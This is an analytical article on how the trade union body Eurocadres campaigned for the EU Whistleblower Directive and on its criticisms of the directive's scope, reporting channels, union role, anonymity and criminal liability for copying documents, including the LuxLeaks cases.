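# Eurocadres on the gaps in the EU Whistleblower Directive and the case for revising it

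## How Eurocadres campaigned for an EU whistleblower law, 2016–2019

Directive (EU) 2019/1937 is the European Union's law on whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing they learned of through their work. It requires member states to protect them from retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. Eurocadres, a European trade union body for professionals and managers, campaigned for such a law from 2016 until the EU adopted one in October 2019. Several of its later criticisms of the directive repeat demands it had made while the law was still a draft.

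Eurocadres is short for the Council of European Professional and Managerial Staff. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, it developed under the auspices of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and represents the professionals and managers in ETUC's member unions. Eurocadres puts their number at almost six million. Eurofound also lists Eurocadres, ETUC and CEC European Managers as the three employee confederations that may take part in the EU's cross-industry social dialogue, the formal talks between unions and employers on employment matters.

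At its 2017 congress, Eurocadres claimed in *Wild West of Whistleblowers* that its members are the people most likely to come across information that ought to be disclosed. Its *Whistleblowing Toolkit*, a 2020 guide for unions, points out that managers take the first report from a worried colleague, run the investigation and decide what happens next. Some also have a professional duty to report misconduct, and all of them are employees whom an employer can punish. The toolkit cites a 2018 global study in which employees made 53% of the reports of occupational fraud, but that figure covers employees in general, so it supports the case for protecting insiders more than any special claim about managers.

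### The platform and the missing legal basis

Eurocadres made legal protection for whistleblowers one of its aims at its 2013 congress, according to its *Annual Report 2019*. It began serious work only after lobbying in 2014 and 2015 on the Trade Secrets Directive, an EU law on confidential business information. Whistleblowing had become the most disputed part of that law. Supporters of a separate whistleblower directive met at Eurocadres' invitation in April 2016, its then president Martin Jefflén recalled in Eurocadres' *Santa came early to whistleblowers. Now the work starts* (2019). The group launched publicly as WhistleblowerProtection.EU on 17 October 2016 with 48 organisations. By December 2019 it had 89, including trade unions, journalists' federations and anti-corruption groups.

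The platform deliberately stayed informal. Its members shared information and agreed on one joint text, but otherwise lobbied under their own names. That text, Eurocadres' *Whistleblowers need EU protection*, called for legislation that would cover many areas of activity and protect non-employees as well as employees. For ten months, a grant from the Open Society Initiative for Europe helped Eurocadres employ an extra campaign officer.

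Some countries already had their own whistleblower laws, but Jefflén argued in Eurocadres' *Whistleblowers must be protected* (2016) that an EU law was needed too. Jefflén gave the example of a French worker who lives in Spain, works for a German company and learns of wrongdoing at its factory in Poland. The worker could not easily find out which country's rules applied, or whether any did. The Commission at the time preferred to add protection sector by sector, and Jefflén thought this patchwork dangerous for the same reason.

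The EU can legislate only where a treaty article gives it the power to do so, and in 2016 the Commission maintained that no article allowed a general whistleblower law. In May of that year, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament published its own draft directive, based on the EU's powers over workers' rights. Eurocadres' *EU whistleblower protection is possible* welcomed the draft as proof that a legal basis existed.

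When the Commission held a public consultation, Eurocadres and some of its partners wrote a template reply, which the campaigning group WeMove.EU circulated widely. The Commission received 5,707 responses, of which 99.4% favoured protecting whistleblowers. Given the template, that percentage is better evidence of how well the campaign mobilised people than of what Europeans in general thought. The campaigners had also started a first petition when the platform launched in October 2016, and they delivered its 81,063 signatures to the Commission's justice department in November 2017. Meanwhile, leaks had changed the politics. LuxLeaks had exposed Luxembourg's tax deals with multinationals, and the Panama Papers had exposed offshore companies and their owners. Eurocadres' toolkit credits both the lobbying and the timing of these scandals. Greens/EFA (2018) likewise traced the Commission's change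 of course to calls from Parliament, unions, journalists, civil society and some governments. Eurocadres was therefore one of many campaigners, though it had organised a good number of the others.

On 9 April 2018, shortly before the Commission was due to act, Eurocadres published its recommendations for a whistleblower directive in *Cross-border workers at risk*, a 24-page report that argued for EU-wide protection (Lewis and Myers, 2018). According to Agence Europe's *Eurocadres publishes recommendations for new whistleblower directive*, the report covered the organisation's main arguments, including how to define a whistleblower.

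The Commission published its proposal on 23 April 2018 without taking the workers'-rights route. It relied instead on 17 treaty articles, each supporting a different area of EU law, according to a January 2019 note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The Council's lawyers still objected to including several of those areas, such as competition law and corporate tax, and the member states spent part of the winter finding other articles to support them. The sectoral method overcame the problem of 2016, but it also limited protection to a list of policy areas that left out workers' rights, a restriction Eurocadres later attacked.

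### The demands of November 2018

Eurocadres called the proposal a "surprisingly good start". On 19 November 2018, the day before the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted on it, Eurocadres set out seven demands for changes, which Wahl recorded in *Trade Union Organisation Calls For Robust Whistleblower Directive*. Jefflén reviewed the vote soon afterwards in Eurocadres' *EU parliament vote strengthens whistleblower protection*.

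| What Eurocadres asked for | What the committee voted for on 20 November 2018 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards so that no state could use the directive to weaken better national law | A "non-regression" clause to that effect |
| A rethink of the rule that people report to their employer first, and easier access to authorities | Internal and external reporting on an equal footing |
| Provisions on people who report anonymously | Explicit mention of anonymous reports, with protection if the person's identity later comes out |
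| A right to consult a trade union and have it as representative | Union representation at any stage of reporting |
| Cover for reports about working conditions and workers' rights | Cover for violations of workers' rights |
| Removal of the clause on "malicious reporting" | Narrower wording about reports "demonstrated to be knowingly false" |
| No replacement of "reasonable grounds to believe" with "good faith" | "Good faith" kept, but defined as reasonable belief that the report was true and within scope |

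Eurocadres got most of what it wanted from the committee, though it accepted a compromise on the last two points. Before the directive could become law, Parliament still had to agree a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Their three-way negotiations with the Commission, known as trilogues, began on 29 January 2019.

### Whether to report to the employer first

Under the Commission's proposal, a whistleblower generally had to use the employer's own reporting channel before approaching a competent authority, such as a regulator or the police. Going to the press or the public came last. The Council kept this order.

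Georgiadou (2018), a Commission official writing in a personal capacity, listed the exceptions in *The European Commission's Proposal for Strengthening Whistleblower Protection*. A person could go straight to an authority if no internal channel existed, if they were not an employee and did not have to use the internal channel, or if the channel had failed or could not reasonably be expected to work. The last ground could include fear of retaliation, involvement of senior management, a danger that somebody would destroy evidence, or an urgent threat to life or the environment.

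Eurocadres wanted the whole requirement removed. *Whistleblowers directive still needs to change* (Jefflén, 2019) presents its case most fully, and part of that case was specific to managers. Only reports made through the dedicated whistleblowing channel counted as internal reporting. An employee who told a supervisor instead, which is how most concerns surface, would have had no protection. Employees would have been safest bypassing their managers, who would then have lost information they need to do their jobs.

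Jefflén's other arguments concerned reports to authorities:

- An internal report warns the people it accuses, who may then hide or destroy evidence.
- Anyone who learns of a crime at work should have the same right as other citizens to go to the police.
- The exceptions offered little comfort, because the whistleblower would have to prove that one applied.

The third of these is the strongest, since the exceptions already covered most of the situations Eurocadres feared. The two sides disagreed about who should bear the risk if a whistleblower misjudged whether an exception applied. An accountant who went straight to the regulator, believing the finance director was implicated, might lose the job and only later learn in court that the judge disagreed. Some people would keep quiet rather than take that risk.

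Both sides accepted that internal reporting is usually the better option, but Jefflén argued that "a good principle can make a disastrous law". A longer version of Jefflén's article, WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Change the whistleblower protection directive* (2019), cited unnamed studies in which 90–97% of whistleblowers reported internally first. If that range is about right, a legal duty to do so would have changed the behaviour of very few people, many of whom probably had good reason to distrust their employer.

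Supporters of the rule had two main reasons. Georgiadou argued that it would bring information quickly to the people closest to the problem and best able to fix it, and that it would prevent unjustified damage to reputations. The Council of the European Union gave the same reasons in its January draft, along with employers' interest in managing their own organisations. The argument about speed is fair, although encouraging people to report internally could work nearly as well as requiring them to. The argument about reputation is weaker, because the damage the Council described in its draft comes from public disclosure. A report to a regulator, which must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, does not make the information public, and the proposal already put public disclosure last.

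Managers' organisations differed in what they emphasised. CEC European Managers (2018) stressed that senior staff often owe their companies special duties of secrecy and sometimes legally represent their employer. It therefore paid particular attention to confidentiality and protecting business interests.

### The letter, the petitions and the Council's retreat

In February 2019 the platform's members published an open letter urging the Council to accept Parliament's position on reporting channels. Jefflén counted 79 signatories, while the platform's copy, WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Making whistleblowing work for Europe* (2019), gives 81. In Transparency International EU's version, also titled *Making whistleblowing work for Europe* (2019), the signatories argued that regulators cannot do their work without direct access to information, and that no evidence showed such access drawing people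 away from internal channels. On 1 March ETUC also warned against a directive that would protect companies more than whistleblowers, according to Agence Europe's *'Whistleblowers' directive, European Trade Union Confederation urges Council to drop ballot* (2019).

Eurocadres and WeMove.EU had also opened a second petition, which gathered 100,652 signatures in 29 days. Eurocadres' *New petition on whistleblower protection* lists the petition's six demands: direct access to law enforcement, advice from unions and NGOs, representation by a union, safe disclosure to journalists, safeguards for existing national laws, and a broad definition of a whistleblower with no extra test of how the person had obtained the information.

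The better-known total of 280,000 includes about 180,000 signatures that three other organisations, Blueprint for Free Speech, FIBGAR and Riparte il Futuro, had collected over several years. On 4 March 2019, the campaigners presented all the signatures together to Virginie Rozière, the French Socialist who led the negotiations for Parliament, and she passed them to the Council's presidency.

Two days later the member states' ambassadors gave the presidency more room to negotiate on reporting channels. The final trilogue ended just before midnight on 11 March with a compromise that left out the internal-first rule. According to a Council of the European Union note of 14 March, member states were to encourage people to report internally first, but nobody would lose protection by going directly to an authority.

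It is hard to say how much of this was Eurocadres' doing. Belgium and Bulgaria had openly opposed the rule, but Germany and France belonged to a group of states large enough to block a change. Eurocadres says that Parliament's resistance and the platform's pressure together persuaded a few governments to give way. Its one concrete example is that the Whistleblowing International Network, a member of the platform, prompted a debate in the Dutch parliament that helped to shift the Netherlands' position. Outside observers credited Parliament. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2019), which is not an EU body, praised Parliament's work in the trilogue, and eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* reported that Parliament had pushed through the flexible approach. These accounts are compatible, since the platform worked largely by supporting Parliament's negotiators, but the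 only evidence for the platform's contribution comes from the campaigners themselves.

### What the EU adopted, and what Eurocadres counted as gains

Parliament approved the text on 16 April 2019, and the directive entered into force on 16 December. It protects a wide range of people. The European Union's *Article 4 Personal scope* (2019) covers workers and civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, paid or unpaid. It also covers job applicants, facilitators (people who confidentially help a whistleblower report in a work-related context) and third persons, such as colleagues or relatives, who might suffer retaliation because of their connection with the whistleblower.

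To qualify, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it falls within the directive's material scope, the kinds of wrongdoing it covers. These are breaches of EU law in listed areas such as public procurement, food safety and environmental protection. The person must also use one of three routes:

1. **Internal reporting**, inside the organisation where the wrongdoing occurred. Employers with 50 or more workers must set up a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
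2. **External reporting**, to a competent authority. Article 10 of European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) allows this either after an internal report or directly. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in some cases.
3. **Public disclosure**, for instance to a journalist. This has protection only under conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public interest, a risk of retaliation if the person went to an authority, or an authority's failure to take appropriate action on an earlier report.

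Member states must prohibit retaliation, such as suspension, demotion, harassment or dismissal, as well as threats of it. If a whistleblower suffers such treatment and goes to court, the employer has to prove that there were justified grounds for it. All these rules are minimum standards, so national legislators may protect more people or cover more kinds of wrongdoing.

Eurocadres' general assembly adopted a resolution on the new law in Lisbon in October 2019. The accompanying announcement, *Flaws of the whistleblower directive need to be fixed on national level* (2019), named three gains: the reversed burden of proof, the broad personal scope, and protection for people who report directly to an authority. Georgiadou's account of the April 2018 proposal shows that the Commission had already included the reversed burden of proof and most of the broad personal scope, to which Parliament added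 facilitators. Protection for direct reporting was harder to win, because campaigners and Parliament had to overcome resistance from both the Commission and the Council. Jefflén later called it the most impressive win of the process. The rest of the announcement dealt with gaps in the directive, which Eurocadres now asked national governments to close.

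## Objections on scope and on the role of trade unions, 2019–2021

Eurocadres' resolution of 17 October 2019, "Whistleblower protection not yet at the finishing line", is listed in its *Our Positions*. As Eurocadres summarised it, the resolution called first for a secure right to consult a trade union and be represented by one, and second for a wider material scope that would include workers' rights, discrimination and occupational health and safety. Jefflén had urged unions to press for both that July in WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Be prepared for transposition* (2019).

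Eurocadres set out its reasons in April 2021 in *EU whistleblowing provisions need adjustments in member states*, a WhistleblowerProtection.EU article by its head of EU affairs, Janina Mackiewicz. Governments had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the directive, meaning to pass national laws that put it into effect, so Mackiewicz addressed national legislators and did not ask the EU to revise the directive.

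### How the list of EU laws works

Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers breaches of EU laws in ten areas, from public procurement to data protection. It also covers breaches that harm the EU's financial interests, such as fraud against its budget, and breaches of internal market rules, including those on competition, state aid and some corporate tax arrangements. An act that stays within the letter of these rules but defeats their purpose also counts as a breach.

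A report in one of the ten areas qualifies only if it concerns a specific law listed in the directive's Annex. Under recital 19 (recitals are the numbered paragraphs that introduce a law and guide its interpretation), the list also includes national measures that implement a listed EU law, and if the EU replaces a listed law, the new one takes its place.

A whistleblower may therefore need to know where a rule came from as well as what it requires. Mackiewicz described this as "a difficult call to make". ETUC had objected in June 2018 that workers would sometimes find it impossible to separate EU law from national law, and asked for protection at least where national law implements EU law. Recital 19 largely provides this protection for the listed laws, but purely national rules remain outside the Directive's scope.

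The Annex has no heading for employment law, discrimination or occupational safety, and covers labour matters only under other headings. For example, it lists EU rules on enforcing the Maritime Labour Convention, which sets working conditions for seafarers, under transport safety. A seafarer may therefore be protected when making a complaint that would leave a factory worker unprotected. The Annex also lists laws on the welfare of farm, zoo and laboratory animals, and ETUC complained that the Commission's proposal did more for the health and safety of animals than for that of workers. This accurately described the list, although other EU laws give workers some protection.

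The directive's scope can change, as reports about artificial intelligence show. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission announced that breaches of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, would come under the directive from 2 August 2026. Until then, people who reported such breaches were protected only if the breach also fell under an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. The date appears to have held. Amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed some of the Act, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) explained, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the general application date stayed the same.

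In a guide for people who work with AI companies, Koivula and Koch gave the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. That employee should now be protected, though Koivula and Koch warned that some national laws might not yet be up to date. A colleague who reports illegal working hours at the same company may still have no protection under the directive.

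### The understaffed hospital

Mackiewicz gave the example of health care, where bad working conditions or a lack of resources can easily lead to wrongdoing. The directive covers public health but not working conditions, so an employee may struggle to tell whether it applies. For a nurse on an understaffed hospital ward, for example, that depends on what the nurse reports.

| The nurse reports that... | Position under the directive |
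|---|---|
| Staff regularly miss the rest breaks the law gives them | Outside, as a matter of employment law |
| Nobody has time for the required safety checks on donated blood | Inside, because the Annex lists the EU law on blood safety |
| Patients fall or miss treatment because nobody is there to help | Probably outside, unless the failure also breaches a listed law |

The last case is more awkward than Mackiewicz suggested. In the Annex, "public health" means laws on blood, tissues and organs, medicines, patients' rights in cross-border care, and tobacco, with no general law on patient safety or staffing. A report that most people would call a public health matter can therefore fall outside the directive under either description. In practice, a nurse would probably raise all three problems in one conversation.

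Eurocadres wanted national legislators to remove the need for this sorting by covering breaches of national law as well as EU law, and by doing so in every subject area, which campaigners call a horizontal approach. Each change would solve a different part of the problem. If a country added its own laws on patient safety but kept to the ten areas, the nurse could safely report the falls but not the missed breaks. If it added EU employment law but no purely national law, the nurse might be able to safely report the missed breaks but not the falls.

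The directive allows both extensions. Vigjilenca Abazi, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, also recommended them in *Internal Whistleblowing Channels and the role of Trade Unions*, a June 2021 guide for Eurocadres. If a government would not cover every area, Abazi wanted it to add at least working conditions, occupational safety and health, and non-discrimination. Abazi thought COVID-19 had made this urgent. The pandemic illustrates the point well, since a shortage of protective masks in a care home endangers both staff and residents.

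### Why the legislators limited the scope

The EU needed a treaty power for everything the directive covered. The adopted text rests on twelve treaty articles, which could not have supported a law on breaches of national rules in every field. In recital 5, the European Parliament and Council also argued on policy grounds that common standards should apply where enforcement of EU law needs strengthening, too few whistleblowers come forward, and breaches can seriously harm the public. On this view, the directive protects whistleblowers chiefly to enforce EU law.

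That is a good explanation for leaving purely national law to the member states, but a poor one for leaving out EU employment law. Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU powers over working conditions, and ETUC saw no reason to exclude it from a proposal that already combined so many other articles. ETUC warned that the omission would create a "two-tier system of law" in which labour rights ranked lower. It also accused the Commission of failing to consult unions and employers as the treaty requires. ETUC believed it could have gone to court over this but chose to seek amendments instead. The legislators left the exclusion open to change by telling the Commission to consider adding working conditions when it reviewed the directive.

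Recital 21 offers a different justification, that workers who report breaches of employment law are already protected. Under a 1989 directive on safety at work, employers may not put workers at a disadvantage for asking that a hazard be reduced, and workers can go to the authorities if the employer does too little. This protection is narrower because it lacks the whistleblower directive's presumption that harm after a report was retaliation. A nurse dismissed after complaining about a broken patient hoist could therefore find it harder to prove retaliation than one dismissed after complaining about contaminated blood.

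A further worry is that a wider scope would fill reporting channels with personal disputes. Recital 22 of the directive already addresses this by letting member states send conflicts between the whistleblower and another worker to other procedures. In its toolkit of November 2020, Eurocadres similarly distinguished a person with a grievance, who wants a personal remedy, from a whistleblower, who has witnessed something that affects others. Eurocadres acknowledged that some cases fall in between, such as widespread bullying or sexual misconduct by a senior member of staff, and that these may be better handled as whistleblowing.

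### How far a reasonable belief helps

Article 6 makes the hospital problem less severe, because whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their report falls within the Directive's scope. A nurse who sees "public health" in Article 2 and assumes that it includes patient safety has a decent claim to protection, even if a court later finds that no listed law applies.

The rule offers little protection to a nurse who knows that the complaint is about rest breaks. In borderline cases, a court decides whether the rule applies, long after the nurse has had to decide whether to speak. ETUC expected the outcome to depend on whether the court believed the worker and how much leeway it allowed. Article 20 offers some help beforehand by requiring member states to make free, independent advice available. Where national law provides for it, an authority can also certify that a person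 qualifies for protection.

Mackiewicz wanted national laws to define a reasonable belief and suggested a test from American case law, under which a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer with similar knowledge, training and background could agree with the whistleblower. This test would probably protect the nurse, but it might give less protection to some of the professionals Eurocadres represents, because a court could expect a compliance manager or a company lawyer to know what is in the Annex. Mackiewicz also described the rule as a "public interest test", but Article 6 does not separately require whistleblowers to show that a report serves the public interest.

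Eurocadres had a better case for including workers' rights in the directive's scope than for its broader claim that uncertainty about the scope leaves whistleblowers unprotected. Even so, the uncertainty may discourage people from reporting if they have to consult a lawyer about the origin of a rule.

### What the directive gives union representatives

Eurocadres accepted that the directive protects facilitators, and Jefflén included them in the July 2019 list of protected people. Article 5(8) limits the term to natural persons, which excludes organisations. Where relevant, Article 4(4) gives facilitators the same protection against retaliation as the whistleblower.

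Under Recital 41, union representatives should be protected both when they advise and support a whistleblower and when they report something themselves as workers. An employer may not, for example, demote a representative for helping a colleague write a report. Eurocadres' objection concerned two other matters, the worker's right to involve a union and the position of the union as an organisation. Mackiewicz listed five demands, which the directive meets to very different degrees.

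#### Advice and representation

Mackiewicz wanted protection to begin when a person seeks advice from a union. Article 3(4) preserves national rules that let workers consult their union and protect them from reprisals for doing so, but it does not create such rules in countries that lack them.

This matters most to someone who consults a union and then decides not to report. The directive's protection, including its exemption from liability for breaking confidentiality, depends on a report or a public disclosure, and this person has made neither. Recital 45 adds some confusion by naming trade unions, along with the media and elected officials, among those to whom a person might disclose information publicly. An employer could therefore argue that telling a union is a public disclosure, which is protected only under strict conditions. That would be a strange reading of a confidential conversation,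 and national legislators could easily rule it out. In 2018, ETUC had asked for a guarantee that discussing a possible report with a union would not count as a breach of confidentiality, whether or not the worker went ahead.

The gap on representation is clearer. No article gives a whistleblower the right to bring a union representative to a meeting or to have the union speak for them, although Parliament's legal affairs committee had voted for union representation in 2018. Protection as a facilitator bars the employer from punishing the representative, but the employer can still keep the representative out of the meeting. Member states must offer whistleblowers advice and, in some proceedings, legal aid, but they need not involve unions in providing either.

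#### Unions that carry or receive reports

Sometimes a union reports wrongdoing in its own name so that no member has to come forward. Mackiewicz suggested protecting unions that do this. The directive requires both reporting persons and facilitators to be natural persons, and Koivula and Koch point out that support organisations are therefore not covered as facilitators. A union meets neither definition, although the official who signs its report may be protected as an individual.

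A union might get around this through Article 4(4), which also protects legal entities that a whistleblower owns, works for or is "otherwise connected with in a work-related context". The union could argue that a whistleblower's membership is such a connection. However, recital 41 gives blacklisting, business boycotts and refusals to provide services as examples of retaliation, which suggests that the legislators mainly had companies in mind. The argument also requires an individual whistleblower, and a collective report is often meant to avoid identifying one. The missing protection could matter because an employer, though it cannot dismiss a union, can sue one for defamation or for disclosing trade secrets.

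Mackiewicz proposed that union representatives should receive internal reports, which the Directive already allows but does not require. Under Article 8(5), an employer can give this task to a designated person or department or to an outside party, and recital 54 includes union representatives among the possible outside parties. However, whoever follows up a report must be impartial, and Eurocadres warned in its toolkit that the whistleblower and the accused may belong to the same union. It advised giving each of them a different representative, with no contact between the two. This separation would be harder to maintain if the union also received and assessed the report.

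The fifth demand was for unions to negotiate whistleblowing procedures with employers whenever possible. Article 8(1) requires consultation and agreement with the social partners (unions and employers' organisations), but only "where provided for by national law". ETUC had wanted negotiation to be compulsory so that employers could not design reporting channels alone. The final wording mainly protects unions that already have strong bargaining rights.

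### Eurocadres' advice and research for unions

While governments were preparing their laws, Eurocadres advised unions on what they could do themselves. It wrote its toolkit with Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, and relied on Protect's expertise instead of new research. It recommended that unions negotiate company policies that accept reports about health and safety even if the law does not require it. Such a policy can give workers a safe place to report, but it cannot change who has to prove retaliation in court. Eurocadres also advised unions to raise some concerns collectively, so that an employer has no single person to blame.

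One of the toolkit's case studies shows why a right to union advice is not enough alone. Rosa, a team manager at a pharmaceutical research facility, looks at the calendar of the project's overseer, Dr Cole, and suspects a conflict of interest. Rosa's union warns only that raising the matter could make Rosa liable for a data breach, and Rosa holds back. Dr Cole later publishes a report that exaggerates the drug's benefits. Eurocadres commented that the directive might have protected Rosa from liability, and that better advice could have brought the concern out earlier. It recommended special training for union representatives.

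Abazi's guide went further on the role of unions. It recommended that they should:

- agree to the reporting channel and its procedures before the employer introduces them;
- have a place in the department that receives reports;
- have legal recognition as facilitators and help to resolve conflicts with management;
- receive information every year about whistleblowing cases and what the employer did about them.

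The second and third recommendations need care, because a representative who supports a whistleblower should not also help to judge the report.

The guide came from a project that Eurocadres and Abazi carried out between March 2020 and October 2021 with funding from the Commission. *Whistleblowing in European companies* (Abazi, 2021) describes the method. The pandemic prevented the in-person interviews planned for the second half of 2020, so Abazi used an online questionnaire in English, French, Italian and Spanish, with set answers and some opinion questions. Representatives of employers and workers replied from Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Attempts to find participants in Germany, Greece, Estonia, Hungary and Poland failed, so Abazi relied on existing studies and webinars to form a wider picture.

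Abazi found that industrial relations vary greatly across the EU and that in some countries unions have too small a role to take an active part in reporting. The report proposes that unions support individuals with information and advice, act on reports (if necessary by taking them over), and advocate better rules. These are sensible suggestions, but the survey is weak evidence that they work. Abazi does not give the number of respondents or a breakdown of their answers, and central and eastern Europe is almost entirely missing. The report also states that research "repeatedly shows" that unions must play a role in internal reporting, but cites only one article, about unions in the United Kingdom.

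## Objections on reporting routes, anonymity, documents and proof, 2018–2021

A worker whose report clearly falls within the directive's scope can still lose protection by telling the wrong person, or be prosecuted for taking the wrong documents. Eurocadres raised several such objections while the directive was a draft, and after its adoption asked national legislators to address those that remained.

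### Telling a manager or the personnel department

Suppose a quality engineer tells the head of production that somebody has falsified safety certificates, but never uses the company's whistleblowing channel. Three days later, the company dismisses the engineer. Whether the directive helps the engineer depends on how a court reads several of its articles together.

Article 5(4) defines internal reporting as the oral or written communication of information on breaches "within a legal entity". Monday's conversation fits that definition. However, Article 6(1)(b) protects people who reported internally "in accordance with Article 7", and Article 7 refers to the channels that Article 8 requires employers to set up. Such a channel must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential and have an impartial person to follow up reports, and a talk in the head of production's office offers neither.

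Eurocadres became more cautious in its objection about reports to supervisors. Jefflén had objected that the draft left them unprotected. By July 2019, Jefflén was complaining in a WhistleblowerProtection.EU article that the adopted text was "not clear enough", which is a fairer description. The proposed remedy was still for national laws to state that a report to a line manager, a supervisor or the personnel department counts. Mackiewicz added in 2021 that this would make it easier for people to speak up.

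The Whistleblowing International Network's *All internal reporting must be clearly protected by law* supports the same change. It argues that sending every report through designated "middlemen" causes delay, and that some employees, such as inspectors and auditors, report problems because their job requires it. These employees include many of the professionals Eurocadres represents. In *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, Nowers (2026) writes that they remain poorly protected. When two campaign groups scored all 27 national laws against 20 standards, protection for reports made as part of a person's duties scored lowest, at 14.8%.

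The best reply to Eurocadres is that the directive leaves room for such reports. Recital 53 lets each organisation choose its own channels, and recital 56 suggests that a smaller company might designate its chief human resources officer to receive reports. A worker who goes to that officer is then using the official channel. Article 7 also provides only that people "may" use the channels, and a court could read that word together with the broad definition in Article 5(4) to protect the engineer.

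That outcome is far from certain, and Article 12(3) of the directive suggests that the gap is real. If a report reaches the wrong official at a public authority, that official must keep the whistleblower's identity secret and promptly forward it to the right one. The directive has no matching rule for a manager who receives a report outside the employer's channel.

Employers might object that any remark in a corridor would then trigger the seven-day deadline for an acknowledgement and the duty to keep records. A national law could avoid this by protecting the worker from retaliation no matter who heard the report, while applying the deadlines only to the official channel. The problem matters less than it did under the draft, because the worker can now go straight to an authority, but the employer could still retaliate before the worker has made a formal report.

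### Anonymous reports

In November 2018 Eurocadres asked for provisions to protect people who report anonymously, as Wahl recorded. Article 6(3) of the directive provides this protection to people who report or publicly disclose information anonymously. If they are later identified and suffer retaliation, they have the same protection as any other whistleblower who meets the directive's conditions.

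Article 6(2) of the directive lets each member state decide whether employers and authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports, except where other EU law already requires it. WeMoral's *2026 Report On Whistleblower Directive Transposition Across The EU* (2026) counts three states that require companies to accept such reports and three that bar or exclude them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to national law, since investigators may be unable to question an anonymous person and an accused colleague may find it harder to answer the allegation. But online platforms can let investigators exchange messages with a whistleblower without learning their name, and according to recital 17 the Commission had already introduced an anonymous reporting tool for competition cases. If such a tool suits cartel investigations, it should also suit a large company.

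Anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified can also have trouble getting protection, because in a retaliation case they must first establish that they made a report. Under Recital 90, authorities should supply proof that an external report took place, but they can hardly confirm who sent an unsigned letter. The sender would need other evidence, such as a case number or a dated copy.

Eurocadres did not include anonymity in the lists of remaining problems it published in July 2019, October 2019 and April 2021. It seems to have considered the demand met, or at least less urgent than the others.

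### Documents and the LuxLeaks case

A report without documents is easy to dismiss, and the documents usually belong to the employer. Article 21(3) frees whistleblowers from liability for obtaining information unless they committed a "self-standing criminal offence" in doing so. In that case, national criminal law decides. The directive does not define the phrase, but in recital 92 the European Parliament and Council gave examples:

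- People have immunity if they copy documents to which they have lawful access, or take them off the premises, even in breach of contract.
- They also have immunity if they read a co-worker's emails or enter areas they do not normally visit, as long as this raises only civil, administrative or employment liability.
- National criminal law continues to govern offences such as physical trespass and hacking.

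Jefflén called the exception a "criminal-offence trap". In its October 2019 announcement, Eurocadres demanded that people be able to use workplace documents for a report without risking criminal liability. Countries differ on what counts as a crime, so reading a colleague's emails, for example, may be a disciplinary matter in one state and a criminal offence in another.

Eurocadres' main example was LuxLeaks. The petition Eurocadres promoted in 2019 named Antoine Deltour, one of the people behind the leak, as someone the directive should cover. In 2021, Mackiewicz wrote for WhistleblowerProtection.EU that the scandal would never have come out if the whistleblower had not copied documents "unlawfully", and urged governments to word their criminal liability clauses carefully.

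The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) describes the events. The court, which is not an EU body, hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. In October 2010, the day before leaving the accountancy firm PwC, Deltour copied 45,000 pages, including 538 folders of agreements between the Luxembourg tax authorities and PwC's clients. Deltour gave the tax documents to a journalist the following summer. Another PwC employee, Raphaël Halet, contacted the same journalist after the first revelations and in late 2012 handed over 16 documents, mostly tax returns.

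In June 2016 a Luxembourg court convicted them both of theft from their employer, fraudulent access to a computer system and other offences, and gave them suspended prison sentences and fines. The appeal judges then acquitted Deltour of handing over the documents but not of taking them, because he had not yet intended to publish them when he took them in October 2010. Jefflén later described much the same problem. Luxembourg's Court of Cassation rejected the distinction in January 2018, reasoning that protection would be ineffective unless it extended to every offence involved. That May, in a new appeal judgment, judges acquitted Deltour of taking the tax documents too. His only remaining conviction concerned internal training documents he had copied at the same time, and the judges suspended the pronouncement of a sentence for it.

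Halet's case took longer. The appeal judges dropped the prison sentence but kept a fine of €1,000, because they thought the harm to PwC outweighed the limited value of the tax returns to the public. On 14 February 2023, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction violated Halet's freedom of expression. It found that the Luxembourg judges had taken too narrow a view of the public interest and had considered only the damage to PwC. The court weighed the interests itself and concluded that the public interest was greater, even after counting the theft of data and the breach of professional secrecy against Halet. Luxembourg had to pay Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs. Four of the dissenting judges argued that a status that exempts people from criminal law needs strict criteria, and that the majority had made public interest too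 vague a concept.

Eurocadres was right that LuxLeaks depended on unlawful copying, but Deltour and Halet both eventually won on the tax documents without the directive. National courts must respect the Convention when they apply criminal law, and under recital 92 they should consider whether the whistleblower's act was necessary and proportionate. This is the best reply to Eurocadres, but it would do little to reassure an employee deciding whether to copy a folder, since Halet waited more than ten years for a decision that still divided the judges.

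National legislators could remove much of the doubt by stating that employees commit no offence when they copy documents they can lawfully access and need for a report. Hacking and burglary would remain crimes. Article 21(4) sensibly gives no immunity for acts that are not necessary to reveal a breach, a limit that Deltour's training documents illustrate.

A whistleblower who commits an offence to obtain information should still have the directive's protection against retaliation, since Article 6 sets no condition on how they obtained it. But the employer may well give the offence as its reason for dismissing them.

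### What counts as a reasonable belief

Whistleblowers are protected even if they are wrong, because Article 6(1)(a) requires only a reasonable belief at the time of the report that the information was true. The adopted article does not use the term "good faith", as Eurocadres had asked in 2018. Recital 32 makes the person's motives irrelevant, so an employee who exposes fraud out of dislike for the boss is covered.

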